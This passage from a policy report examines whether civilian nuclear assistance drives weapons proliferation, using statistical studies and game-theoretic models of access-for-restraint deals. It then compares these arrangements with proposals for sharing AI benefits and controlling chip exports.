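His lists of countries already weaken the case against reactors. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, which were all in dangerous positions during the Cold War. Seventeen countries pursued weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor came into service, but the energy programme came first in only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan). Of those five, only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

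Miller then compared the rates at which countries with and without reactors started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000. He counted in country-years (one country in one year).

| Power reactors | Country-years | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
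| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |

When Miller included reactors under construction, countries with energy programmes were more than twice as likely to start a weapons programme. But their rate, 0.51 per cent of 780 country-years, represents only four weapons programmes, compared with about eleven in countries without reactors. If reactors made no difference, a gap that wide would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The estimate can also change with the classification of a single country. Iran had stopped building its reactors when it began its weapons work, and without Iran the estimated effect falls by about a quarter.

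Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a reactor. Miller ran nine regressions, using three measures of an energy programme and different sets of control variables. Energy programmes were associated with a slightly lower chance of seeking weapons in seven of them, and the association was not statistically significant in any of the nine. Among the models that controlled for income and industry, the highest estimate was that countries with energy programmes had 40 per cent higher odds of seeking weapons. In the same model, countries with substantial industry had about seven times the odds of those without.

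Among countries that sought a bomb, those with energy programmes were also not clearly more likely to succeed. Four of the nine that had an energy programme at the end of their weapons effort succeeded (44 per cent), as did three of the eight that did not (38 per cent). Miller put North Korea in the second group because its reactors were secret and not connected to power lines. If it belongs in the first, the success rates become 50 and about 29 per cent, which fits much better with the conventional fear that energy programmes help countries build bombs.

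Miller admits that his data can detect only large effects, so they cannot show that reactors are harmless. But they make it unlikely that reactors are a leading cause of weapons programmes, since an effect that strong should have appeared in at least some of his tests.

His explanation is that reactors make a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build. When a country announces a nuclear power programme, it attracts the attention of intelligence agencies, which can watch its purchases and its engineers. Importing fuel also usually brings inspections. A secret programme avoids much of this scrutiny. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enrichment work that foreign governments largely missed. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme there and judged that Iraq's progress would depend on obtaining a large reactor from abroad.

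Sanctions also do more harm to a country that depends on foreign reactor fuel for electricity. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and 11 of them belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Both restraints exist largely because suppliers feared the spread of weapons and attached conditions to their exports, which is why Miller calls the old fear of reactors a partly "self-defeating prophecy." His result comes from reactors sold under inspection, often by suppliers that could cut off the fuel, so a supplier that sold reactors without those conditions could not expect the same record.

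### When help weakens a weapons effort

Hymans's argument that civilian help can set a weapons effort back has some statistical support. He reports that Philipp Bleek's hazard models supported neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig, and that in some of the models, countries with more civilian help were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that help could have this effect and suspected that he had omitted some other factor. Hymans thinks the effect may be real.

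He says most writers on nuclear trade assume that recipients get everything suppliers provide. Research on technology transfer to poor countries suggests that recipients often get much less, because engineers learn the hardest parts by practice and suppliers seldom pass on that experience. Kroenig's account of Pakistan fits this research. Chinese technicians stayed at its enrichment plant until it was fully working, a service that ordinary civilian aid does not include.

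Hymans also argues that a weapons programme needs its best scientists to spend years on secret work, and that foreign training gives them alternatives. He draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that people dissatisfied with an organisation can leave, protest or stay loyal. Scientists with foreign contacts find it easier to leave, and those who stay are freer to argue.

He tests this on Yugoslavia under Tito, which received generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe when suppliers imposed few controls. If civilian help reliably speeds up nuclear programmes, it should have done so there. But Yugoslav scientists with international ties were more likely to resist the regime's plans or move abroad, and the programme eventually collapsed.

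Yugoslavia is a single case, and India is a counter-example, because its scientists also had wide foreign contacts and still built a nuclear device. Hymans says that help strengthened some countries' capacity to build weapons and weakened others'. If so, the statistical studies could find a positive average effect, a negative one or none, depending on which countries they included.

### Few bombs, secret programmes and willing members

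Researchers have improved their methods but still have few cases to study. Only nine countries had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000, yet researchers have offered more than thirty supposedly significant explanations of who seeks or gets them. With so few cases, an analyst can find support for several explanations at once and has no new cases to test them on.

The few cases are also uncertain because governments hide when they start and stop weapons programmes, and sometimes whether they had one. Kroenig, Miller and Bleek all had to judge the evidence and assign dates that the countries never published. Under Bleek's classification, countries without an energy programme have the better success rate, 60 per cent against 50, but moving North Korea to the other group reverses the order. Researchers can honestly disagree about such judgements, and any of these disagreements can change a conclusion.

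Selection is a deeper problem that better records would not solve. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, explains it by dividing treaty members into three groups. Some countries never wanted nuclear weapons and joined because doing so required no sacrifice. Others wanted weapons but gave in to pressure, the offer of civilian technology or fear of isolation. In a few countries, one government joined and a later one regretted it. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but datasets list all three as members. Even the countries that wanted weapons have reason to present themselves as willing members.

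If most members never wanted a bomb, the treaty will look effective even if it changed nothing. A true experiment would assign membership at random, and no government would agree to that. The CSIS commentary classes the question of whether the treaty works as what the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke call "fundamentally unidentified", meaning that no amount of available data can isolate the cause.

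Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the best-known attempt to get around this problem in 2016. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, and then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. CSIS reports that they estimated a non-member's chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year at 6.65 per cent, and a member's at 1.14 per cent. They also found that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse this result. This is good evidence that membership restrained some states, but a private wish for a bomb is the kind of large factor that governments hide. Of the 13 quantitative studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

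Selection can distort the results for civilian help in either direction. Governments that secretly want weapons may seek out help, which makes help look more dangerous than it is. Suppliers may also refuse countries they suspect, which makes help look safer than it would be if they sold to anyone. These two errors will not cancel out, and which is larger probably depends on whether the help is a training course or an enrichment plant.

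### What a cautious supplier can use

The evidence for caution is strongest for help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs. Kroenig found that such help had a large effect on proliferation, and Brown and Kaplow found a large effect for IAEA fuel-cycle projects. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, but suppliers have reason to be strict about such sales whether the risk is four times or thirteen times higher. The evidence does not show that every sale ends badly, and it leaves room for exceptions like those suppliers made for Japan.

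The evidence gives a supplier much less reason to refuse an inspected power reactor. Miller's least reassuring comparison, which ignores differences in wealth and industry, implies that about 10 per cent of countries with an energy programme would start a weapons programme within twenty years, against 4 per cent of the others. Allowing for industry removes most of that gap. But the average is a poor guide to any one buyer, and a supplier with a dozen customers has more to fear from one failure than from the average. Canada, for example, misjudged the Indian government in particular, and a regression would not have corrected that mistake.

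The remaining dispute is about training, research reactors and scientific exchange. Fuhrmann considers them risky, Hymans thinks they can hinder a weapons programme, and neither has enough data to settle the question. Most poor countries ask for these kinds of help, so a supplier that refused them would certainly harm many recipients to avoid a small and disputed risk from a few.

Suppliers could also improve how they choose recipients. Kroenig found that countries in a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were somewhat less likely to get the bomb, while countries with an enduring rival were more likely to, though both results were only marginally significant. Helping allies may therefore be fairly safe, but a country that shares an enemy with the supplier has a strong reason to want nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann found that suppliers helped both their allies and their enemies' enemies.

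Refusing nuclear help has risks that these studies hardly measure. They compare countries that got help with countries that did not, but most of the countries without help never asked for it. The results therefore do not show what a determined government does after suppliers turn it away. Spaniel, a political scientist at the University of Pittsburgh, estimates that more than five times as many states could build nuclear weapons as have done so. Refusing to help those states does little to limit their technical capacity. Miller cites work by Scott Kemp showing that a country with modest technical skills could build its own centrifuges without a reactor and would be hard to detect. A supplier that turned such a country away would have no inspectors there and no fuel deliveries to stop.

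## Models of when a trade of access for restraint holds

Some political scientists use formal models to study what would have kept a government in a deal that it later left, which statistical studies cannot show. They make assumptions about what each side wants, knows and can do, then work out which promises each side would have reason to keep. The conclusions apply to a real case only as far as those assumptions do.

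### The commitment problem

No court can force a government to deliver reactor fuel or to abandon a weapons programme. A trade of access for restraint therefore lasts only while both sides gain more by continuing than by leaving. Theorists call such a deal self-enforcing.

A recipient that honours the deal can weaken the supplier's reason to do the same. Suppliers offer access to a country with centrifuges and trained engineers because it might build a bomb. If the country scraps the centrifuges and the engineers find other work, suppliers have less to fear and so less reason to keep providing access. A recipient that foresees this may refuse to sign, even though both sides would have been better off with a deal that lasted. This is the commitment problem, because even a supplier that sincerely intends to provide access for decades cannot bind its future governments.

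Paying everything at the start only reverses the problem, since the recipient can take the money and resume its programme.

Ukraine is an example of a state that could not take back its restraint. Carl Robichaud writes in *Asterisk* that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine traded away the Soviet weapons left on their soil for economic and security assistance. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, but seized Crimea twenty years later. The weapons had given Ukraine less bargaining power than one would expect from their number, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. But once the warheads were gone, Ukraine could not respond to Russia's broken promise by going back on its own.

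### What the risk of cut-off costs the recipient

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A recipient gets a benefit B every year, starting now. It values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit today, which economists call the discount factor. Each year there is also a chance d that the supplier cuts it off permanently. Next year's benefit is therefore worth δ(1 − d)B today, the following year's is worth δ²(1 − d)²B, and so on. The whole series adds up to

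B / (1 − δ(1 − d)).

If B is 10 and δ is 0.9, the deal is worth 100 with no risk of cut-off and about 53 with a 10 per cent risk each year. At that risk, a cut-off comes after about ten years on average, which was a plausible fear for a buyer of reactor fuel in the 1970s.

The recipient compares this value with the value of the option it gives up. A recipient that values a weapons programme at 60 would accept the deal if the yearly risk of cut-off were below about 7 per cent and refuse it otherwise.

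The option is worth much more to some countries than to others. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that a state is willing to build nuclear weapons only if it faces a grave threat and no ally offers reliable protection. For a state without such a threat, the option might be worth 5, and even an unreliable supplier could offer more. Robichaud adds that export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb make the option less attractive. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected that eight more states might have the bomb within ten years. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually built one, but Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

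A recipient that can restart its programme loses less when the supplier leaves. If the restarted programme is worth R at the time of the cut-off, the deal is worth

(B + δdR) / (1 − δ(1 − d)).

| Yearly risk of cut-off | Value of the deal if the recipient cannot restart | Value if it can restart a programme worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 5% | 69 | 81 |
| 10% | 53 | 72 |
| 20% | 36 | 61 |

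If the recipient could restart, it would accept the deal even at a 20 per cent yearly risk, because the deal would still be worth 61, more than the option's 60. If it could restart with no loss, the risk would not affect its decision, and it would sign whenever the yearly benefit exceeded 6, the yearly equivalent of 60.

Suppliers choose whether to cut off a recipient, so the risk of a cut-off is not the fixed number assumed so far. Suppose access costs the supplier 4 a year, or 40 over the long run, and a successful restart of the recipient's programme would do it 70 worth of harm. If a restart were certain to succeed, the supplier would keep providing access. If the recipient's engineers had dispersed and a restart had only an even chance, the expected harm would fall to 35, and the supplier would do better to stop. The ability to restart therefore gives the recipient something to fall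 back on and makes a cut-off less likely.

The 2015 agreement with Iran is better evidence for the first of these effects than for the second. Iran had kept centrifuges, so it could expand enrichment after the United States withdrew in 2018. But the prospect of this did not stop President Trump from withdrawing. He may have expected sanctions to hurt Iran more than Iranian enrichment would hurt the United States.

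Restarting is also dangerous. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model two states, one of which can invest in a weapons programme while the other watches it imperfectly. Without a deal, the watching state waits and attacks when a bomb seems imminent. Both the programme's advances and their discovery depend partly on chance, so the model allows surprise bombs and preventive wars fought by mistake. If the prospect of an attack halved the value of a restart, from 40 to 20, the deal in the example would be worth 62 instead of 72 at a 10 per cent risk of cut-off. After the attacks of 2025 and 2026, a government in Iran's position would probably reduce the value of a restart by more than half.

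Patience makes a deal more valuable but can also make it harder to reach. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models states that first negotiate terms and then enforce them in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side gains by cheating on the other but both do badly if both cheat. States that care more about the future find enforcement easier because they have more to lose from a breakdown, but they also have more reason to hold out for better terms. A permanent, risk-free gain of 1 a year is worth 10 to a recipient with a discount factor of 0.9 and 20 to one with a discount factor of 0.95. Saudi Arabia's refusal to renounce enrichment through more than ten years of talks with Washington fits this logic, though it does not prove that Riyadh reasoned this way.

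### Sharing knowledge instead of paying

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, ask whether the leader in a dangerous technology race can persuade a rival to drop out by sharing some of its discoveries. They model two states, one ahead of the other in artificial intelligence. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits, which the leader keeps if only it has the discovery and the two states split if both do. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. A breakthrough, which they call transformative AI, comes after an unknown number of discoveries. The first state to reach it gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

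Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the deal ends permanently and they compete again. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the laggard gets knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader experiments.

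When ordinary discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far behind is the easiest to satisfy, because it stops research even without a deal. When ordinary discoveries are worth more, the laggard has reason to continue however far behind it is, and the leader has less reason to share as its lead grows. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more ahead prefers to stop sharing, so the deal holds only at a gap of two. They call this the Goldilocks effect.

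Higher stakes can help a deal hold. When Stafford and Trager cut the loser's loss in that example from 4 to 1 per period, the deal failed at every gap. The laggard would have accepted it, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share.

Stafford and Trager also examine what happens if the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge. The gap then widens with each discovery the leader makes. The laggard may eventually fall so far behind that it would not race even without payments, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would want to resume research before that happened. The leader, expecting this, would stop paying even earlier, and so on back to the start. Both sides foresee this, so they don't make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to be a threat.

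Payments fail most clearly when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far off. If discoveries are rare, payments last long enough to be worth having, and in some cases only payments work. Stafford and Trager also mention, but do not model, compensating the laggard by letting it use a technology without learning how it works. I expect this to have the same weakness as payments, since the gap would still widen.

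The deal can survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly while still receiving the leader's discoveries. For some parameter values, the laggard would gain by doing so, and the leader expects this and refuses to share. When the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely or severe, the laggard is better off not cheating, and the deal holds without inspection. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This arrangement is vulnerable because a leader that has discovered nothing for a long time may have nothing left to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell this from cheating.

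Stafford and Trager present the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical example of such a deal. In 1958, American intelligence estimated that several of the countries that later objected to the superpowers' draft could build nuclear weapons within ten years. Stafford and Trager argue that this made the superpowers willing to share civilian technology, while most other states were far enough behind to accept the deal. They acknowledge that the historian Dane Swango disagrees. He points out that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced the bomb, and American testimony to the Senate supports his account of what Washington thought it had promised. The negotiating record supports Stafford and Trager's more modest claim that other states wanted something in return.

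Canada's gift of the CIRUS reactor to India, made in return for a promise of peaceful use, is a harder test for the model. In the model, sharing never brings the laggard closer to the leader, because the leader keeps making discoveries. But the atomic bomb, which the United States had built by 1945, was a fixed goal. Every reactor and training course could bring a recipient closer to it, as CIRUS did for India.

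The result therefore depends on the constant gap, which did not exist for a basic nuclear weapon. Suppliers later tried to create a similar gap by refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing plants but still selling reactors. This can work only if the recipient learns little about the forbidden step from the civilian technology.

The model also ends when one state reaches the breakthrough, so it does not cover whether the winner would keep sharing. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simplification. I think it is an important difference from the treaty, because the superpowers had built the bomb long before they agreed to Article IV. A non-nuclear-weapon state could no longer threaten to get there first. It could only threaten to build a bomb as well, and that threat mattered much less to some suppliers than to others.

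### Restraint enforced by rivals

A government may also give up the bomb because it expects its neighbours to do the same. Its main reward is then security, and access to reactors is an added benefit. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman analyse this case with a game-theoretic model in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015).

Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty had to be both the grand bargain some writers describe and the cartel others describe, through which the superpowers imposed their will. They assume that most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one in which they and many others have the bomb. These states comply voluntarily as long as they trust the others to comply. A few states want nuclear weapons regardless and have to be stopped. The superpowers can coerce a handful of governments but not dozens, so coercion works only if most states comply willingly.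 Voluntary compliance in turn depends on coercion, because a state whose neighbour gets a bomb may reconsider.

The superpowers also have to act together. A superpower that punishes its own friends while its rival protects others bears the burden alone and may lose influence. Coe and Vaynman call this co-operation collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private and it disadvantaged other states. They argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have the bomb. France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow changed the superpowers' minds, since an ally with its own weapons was harder to control.

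Coe and Vaynman then compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply with the treaty. The data support their predictions, and they conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation.

If they are right, the commitment problem is less severe than in a simple trade. The great powers prevent proliferation for their own sake, so they have reason to continue after any one recipient has disarmed. This would help explain why states such as Uruguay have stayed in the treaty although its material benefits to them are modest. It would also mean that a supplier could give much less civilian help than it promised without losing many members, provided it kept their neighbours from building bombs.

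The Soviet reaction to India's 1974 test does not fit the theory well. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti cites Balazs Szalontai's research on Soviet policy. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations had said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". A few years before the test, Moscow had irritably pressed India to support the treaty because it feared that India's objections would encourage West Germany's. By 1974 West Germany had signed, and a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China, so Moscow did not criticise the test.

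The United States behaved similarly when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

The theory therefore depends heavily on both great powers caring more about stopping a particular country from building a bomb than about keeping a useful partner. They often did, but two exceptions in one region within a few years, India and Pakistan, are enough to make a neighbour doubt their protection. Neither country had joined the treaty, so these cases are weaker evidence about how the powers treated members.

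Nuti doubts that trouble with allies led to the collusion. He attributes it mainly to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the need for stability in Europe once each superpower could destroy the other. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that Coe and Vaynman built the model for a world with two superpowers, and asks whether China would co-operate with the United States as the Soviet Union did. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, published in January 2026, warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding that co-operation. Although the think tank advocates renewed talks among the three, its warning is consistent with Russian and Chinese support for Iran after the attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

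### When suppliers compete

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) sets out a verbal theory that starts from the sellers. The market has three kinds of participant. Suppliers sell nuclear technology and want market share. Some buyers want a bomb, or at least the ability to build one quickly. The great powers, which she calls thwarters, try to limit what suppliers can sell.

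When there are many suppliers, a buyer can play them off against each other to get better goods, lower prices and looser conditions. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers could pick four to bid against each other in 210 different ways. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one supplier benefits, because that supplier knows it could lose the sale.

The great powers can stop this only if they co-operate or if one of them dominates. Gheorghe therefore expects proliferation to be slowest when there is a single great power, faster when there are two and fastest when there are several, especially if they are bitter rivals. She counts seven states that acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990 and one from 1991 to 2014. In a later book, *Market of Doom*, she counts more than thirty states that have sought the bomb.

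Her counts exaggerate the role of the market in the early years, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb by 1952, before Atoms for Peace had created much nuclear trade. Without them, the count is four new nuclear states in the 22 years from 1953 to 1974, two in the next 16 and one in the 24 after that. Proliferation still slowed from period to period, as she predicts, but the slowdown in the mid-1970s is smaller than in her counts. With so few cases, one more nuclear state in any period would change these rates considerably.

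The sales of fuel-making plants in the 1970s give her theory mixed support. Several exporters competed, as she expects, and countries that wanted reprocessing plants found willing sellers. American pressure then ended the French sale to South Korea in 1976, and France abandoned its sale to Pakistan in 1978. West Germany, however, went ahead with its sale to Brazil. The number of great powers was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain why the outcomes differed. South Korea's dependence on American protection better explains why it gave up the purchase.

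Gheorghe's result depends on sellers caring most about market share. Kroenig found no support for commercial motives when he studied which states gave the most sensitive nuclear help. France's reactor sales and West Germany's deal with Brazil look commercial, but the Soviet Union's help to China and China's help to Pakistan make more sense as aid to a partner against a shared enemy. A supplier with that motive might share a dangerous technology even if it had no competitors, and a cartel formed to protect profits would not restrain it.

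Competition between suppliers also raises the value of the deal in the worked example. If a recipient that was cut off could find an equally good supplier half the time, a 10 per cent yearly risk of being cut off would become a 5 per cent yearly risk of permanent loss, and the deal would be worth 69 instead of 53. India benefited in this way when France replaced the United States as the supplier of fuel for Tarapur. But competition also weakens the punishment that Stafford and Trager's deal depends on, because a recipient that breaks its promise can look for another supplier too. Pakistan lost its Canadian and French suppliers over its weapons work and later bought six reactors from China.

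## AI proposals and offers that resemble the nuclear exchange

Since 2023, writers on AI policy have proposed several deals that trade the benefits of AI for restraint, some of which name Atoms for Peace or the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model. The American government and American companies already decide who may buy advanced chips and who may use the strongest models. Few of these existing arrangements require a country to renounce a technology, as the treaty did. Washington has mostly asked its partners to help it compete with China, and the terms of access have changed twice within months.

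### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly, secure the supply of chips it runs on, and hinder its adversaries' access to them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy, an exchange he called "a bit analogous to 'Atoms for Peace'". He hoped its adversaries would eventually be better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* and attacks it.

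Under this plan, most countries would receive their share in return for political support, and only the adversaries would give up a technology. The American programme of the 1950s also favoured friends, but its recipients accepted specific duties, such as admitting inspectors to their reactors. Nobody can inspect a country's support for a strategy, so the coalition would have to judge for itself who had earned a share. Amodei's outline includes no outside body to check whether the coalition was sharing as promised.

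Tegmark objects that China would respond by racing too, and both sides would neglect safety to win. He argues that nobody yet knows how to control AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task, so whoever built it first would also lose. He wants the United States and China each to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, allow any AI tool that meets them, and then jointly press other countries to do the same. His plan is closer to the superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe than to a trade, because the two powers would set the terms and other countries would comply.

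Amodei returned to the subject in June 2026 with *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which he calls for independent testing of the largest models and a government power to block the release of any that pose unacceptable risks. He adds that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", which would call for stricter measures. According to Ryan's (2026) summary in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, the essay also proposes that democracies coordinate their rules, share advanced chips and chip-making technology with trusted partners, and deny them to adversaries.

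Ryan replies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA were designed for rivals as well as friends, and that a closed group cannot inspect the places where much of the danger lies. He also objects that poorer countries appear in the essay only once, as recipients of benefits that the coalition might choose to distribute. Article IV, though weakly worded, promised them more than that.

### Chips for Peace

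*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), by a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, gives the fullest version of the nuclear analogy. Under its proposal, member states would regulate the frontier AI built or used on their territory under common standards, aimed only at preventing catastrophes. The states that gain most from AI would pay to spread its benefits, especially to members in the Global South. Members would also coordinate export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from building high-risk systems.

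A member would give up less than a non-nuclear-weapon state did, because it could still build frontier AI that met the standards. Only outsiders would be denied it outright. In return, poorer members could choose among subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to lead in saying which benefits would make the deal attractive.

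Experts from an international body would check compliance by inspecting or evaluating members, as the IAEA does. Members would also assess one another, a practice O'Keefe takes partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Powerful members would use their intelligence services and law enforcement as well. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, and with it the loss of frontier hardware and software.

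O'Keefe worries that a recipient could take its share and then leave. A country that holds the chips, or a model's weights (its trained parameters), can keep using them after it quits. He therefore wants sharing with recipients to be "robust to their defection". The simplest way to achieve this is to run the model on the supplier's computers and let recipients use it over the internet, but that would leave them as exposed to a cut-off as India was at Tarapur.

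He says much less about a supplier that fails to deliver. He expects that allies may eventually want procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states" over export controls, but he does not say what a poorer member could do if the computing capacity it was promised never arrived. He acknowledges that many in the Global South think the IAEA's sharing fell short of its aspirations, and that arms-control bodies have struggled for money.

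### Other plans for conditional sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a similar trade without settling on one design. Countries with frontier AI companies could share the means of building AI, access to finished systems, or money, and could make any of these conditional on joining safety agreements. Earlier "Grand Bargain" agreements, which Dennis and colleagues call successful, worked in much the same way.

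Dennis and colleagues give recipients' fears more weight than O'Keefe does. A supplier could withdraw benefits that a country had planned around, leaving the country more dependent than if it had received nothing. The supplier could also require the country not to develop competing models, or to use only one company's cloud service. Dennis and colleagues conclude that such deals will probably need mechanisms to hold suppliers to their commitments. They also warn that sharing the technology itself could bring a lagging country close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

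They also doubt the value of the reward. In January 2025 OpenAI excluded only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine from ChatGPT, and Anthropic excluded nine states and parts of Ukraine from its Claude models. Nearly every government could therefore get the products without promising anything, and a supplier can trade only what it is able and willing to withhold. Access became more valuable as an offer in 2026, when the US government began to restrict the strongest models.

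*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford, 2025) combines the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's gains "under conditions of safety" and sets out what poorer states need before they are ready to take part. Such preparation can help a country use what it receives, but requiring it can also give a supplier a reason to postpone sharing, which is why developing countries resist security conditions on IAEA projects.

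An older proposal, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), considers an international collaboration to develop or distribute AI. Its members might first have to join a system of AI rules, and it might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes. According to the paper, the obstacles to benefiting from AI go far beyond access, so the collaboration would also need to help with education, infrastructure and local business. Similarly, the IAEA's help with nuclear power is mostly advice.

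*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) follows the NPT's form most closely. Under this draft, states would limit the computing power that goes into advanced AI and report evidence of dangerous development and suspected violations by others. Its Article VII commits each party "to collaborate in good-faith" on measures to ensure that "potential benefits" of safe AI reach the whole world. The article corresponds to the NPT's Article IV, but the phrase "potential benefits" comes from the NPT's Article V, under which recipients got nothing, and "good faith" comes from its Article VI, on disarmament. The duty is also weaker than the one in Article V, where each party undertakes to take the measures itself, because parties to the draft would only collaborate on setting them up. The draft article sets no amount or deadline, so a supplier could satisfy it by attending meetings.

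*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) recommends "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms, data and applications to developing countries. As precedent, the paper cites the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rather than the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Benefits, power and a way back

*Sharing the AI Windfall* starts from American interests and gives the most detail on what each side would exchange. In one example, the United States would give allies monitored access to private frontier models, and the allies would act at home to stop the spread of weaponised AI. A rival would get narrower AI systems suited to defence, in exchange for halting certain high-risk development and not stealing American model weights.

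The essay distinguishes sharing benefits, such as money or monitored access, from sharing power, such as unmonitored use of the best models or a vote on how to use them. Only sharing power would much change the balance between the United States and China. The essay argues that the United States would probably have to share power to persuade China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, because China could otherwise end up with nothing if the United States broke its word. The nuclear suppliers never shared power in this way, since they offered reactors and training but kept their weapons and their votes in the London suppliers' group.

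For smaller trades, the supplier could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, filter their answers, or keep the ability to cut off access at any time. Each of these makes the offer safer for the supplier but less valuable to the recipient, which then has less reason to accept limits in return.

The essay suggests making promises credible through international inspection, formal treaties, and valuable resources held in escrow, which a state would lose if it defaulted. It also proposes small, reversible steps. For example, China might stop some of its work without dismantling it, so that it could resume if the United States defaulted. In the earlier worked example, this ability to restart made the deal worth more. But according to the essay, all these tools would probably fail if one country got far enough ahead. A state that no longer feared sanctions or retaliation could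 break any agreement with little consequence, and others might refuse to sign because they expected this, even if they were wrong.

### Chips: a rule, a withdrawal and Gulf deals

The "AI diffusion rule", which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the first large American attempt to ration AI by country. It sorted countries into tiers. *Pax Silica* (Howell, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council briefing on these tiers. Howell is a former adviser to the British politician Jeremy Corbyn and a strong critic of American policy. Close allies faced minimal restrictions on buying AI chips, a larger group faced licences and limits on quantity, and "countries of concern" faced strict controls or denial. Many European Union members were in the middle group although they were American allies.

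The rule let governments in that group double their allowance of chips if they aligned their export controls and technology security with Washington's, though they had no part in writing it. This was a modest version of the nuclear suppliers' 1992 rule on full safeguards, which also made compliance a condition of normal trade.

The rule also lasted only four months. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. No government lost a benefit it had already earned, and most of the middle group was better off without the limits. But any government that had begun to negotiate on those terms learned that a new administration could cancel them.

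The administration replaced the rule with separate deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology, and Washington agreed to let the country import advanced chips for a large data-centre project. In November the Commerce Department authorised chip sales to state-backed companies in both the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. The Gulf states had to guard the chips, much as a buyer of a listed nuclear item had to accept inspection of it, but they did not have to renounce building AI of their own.

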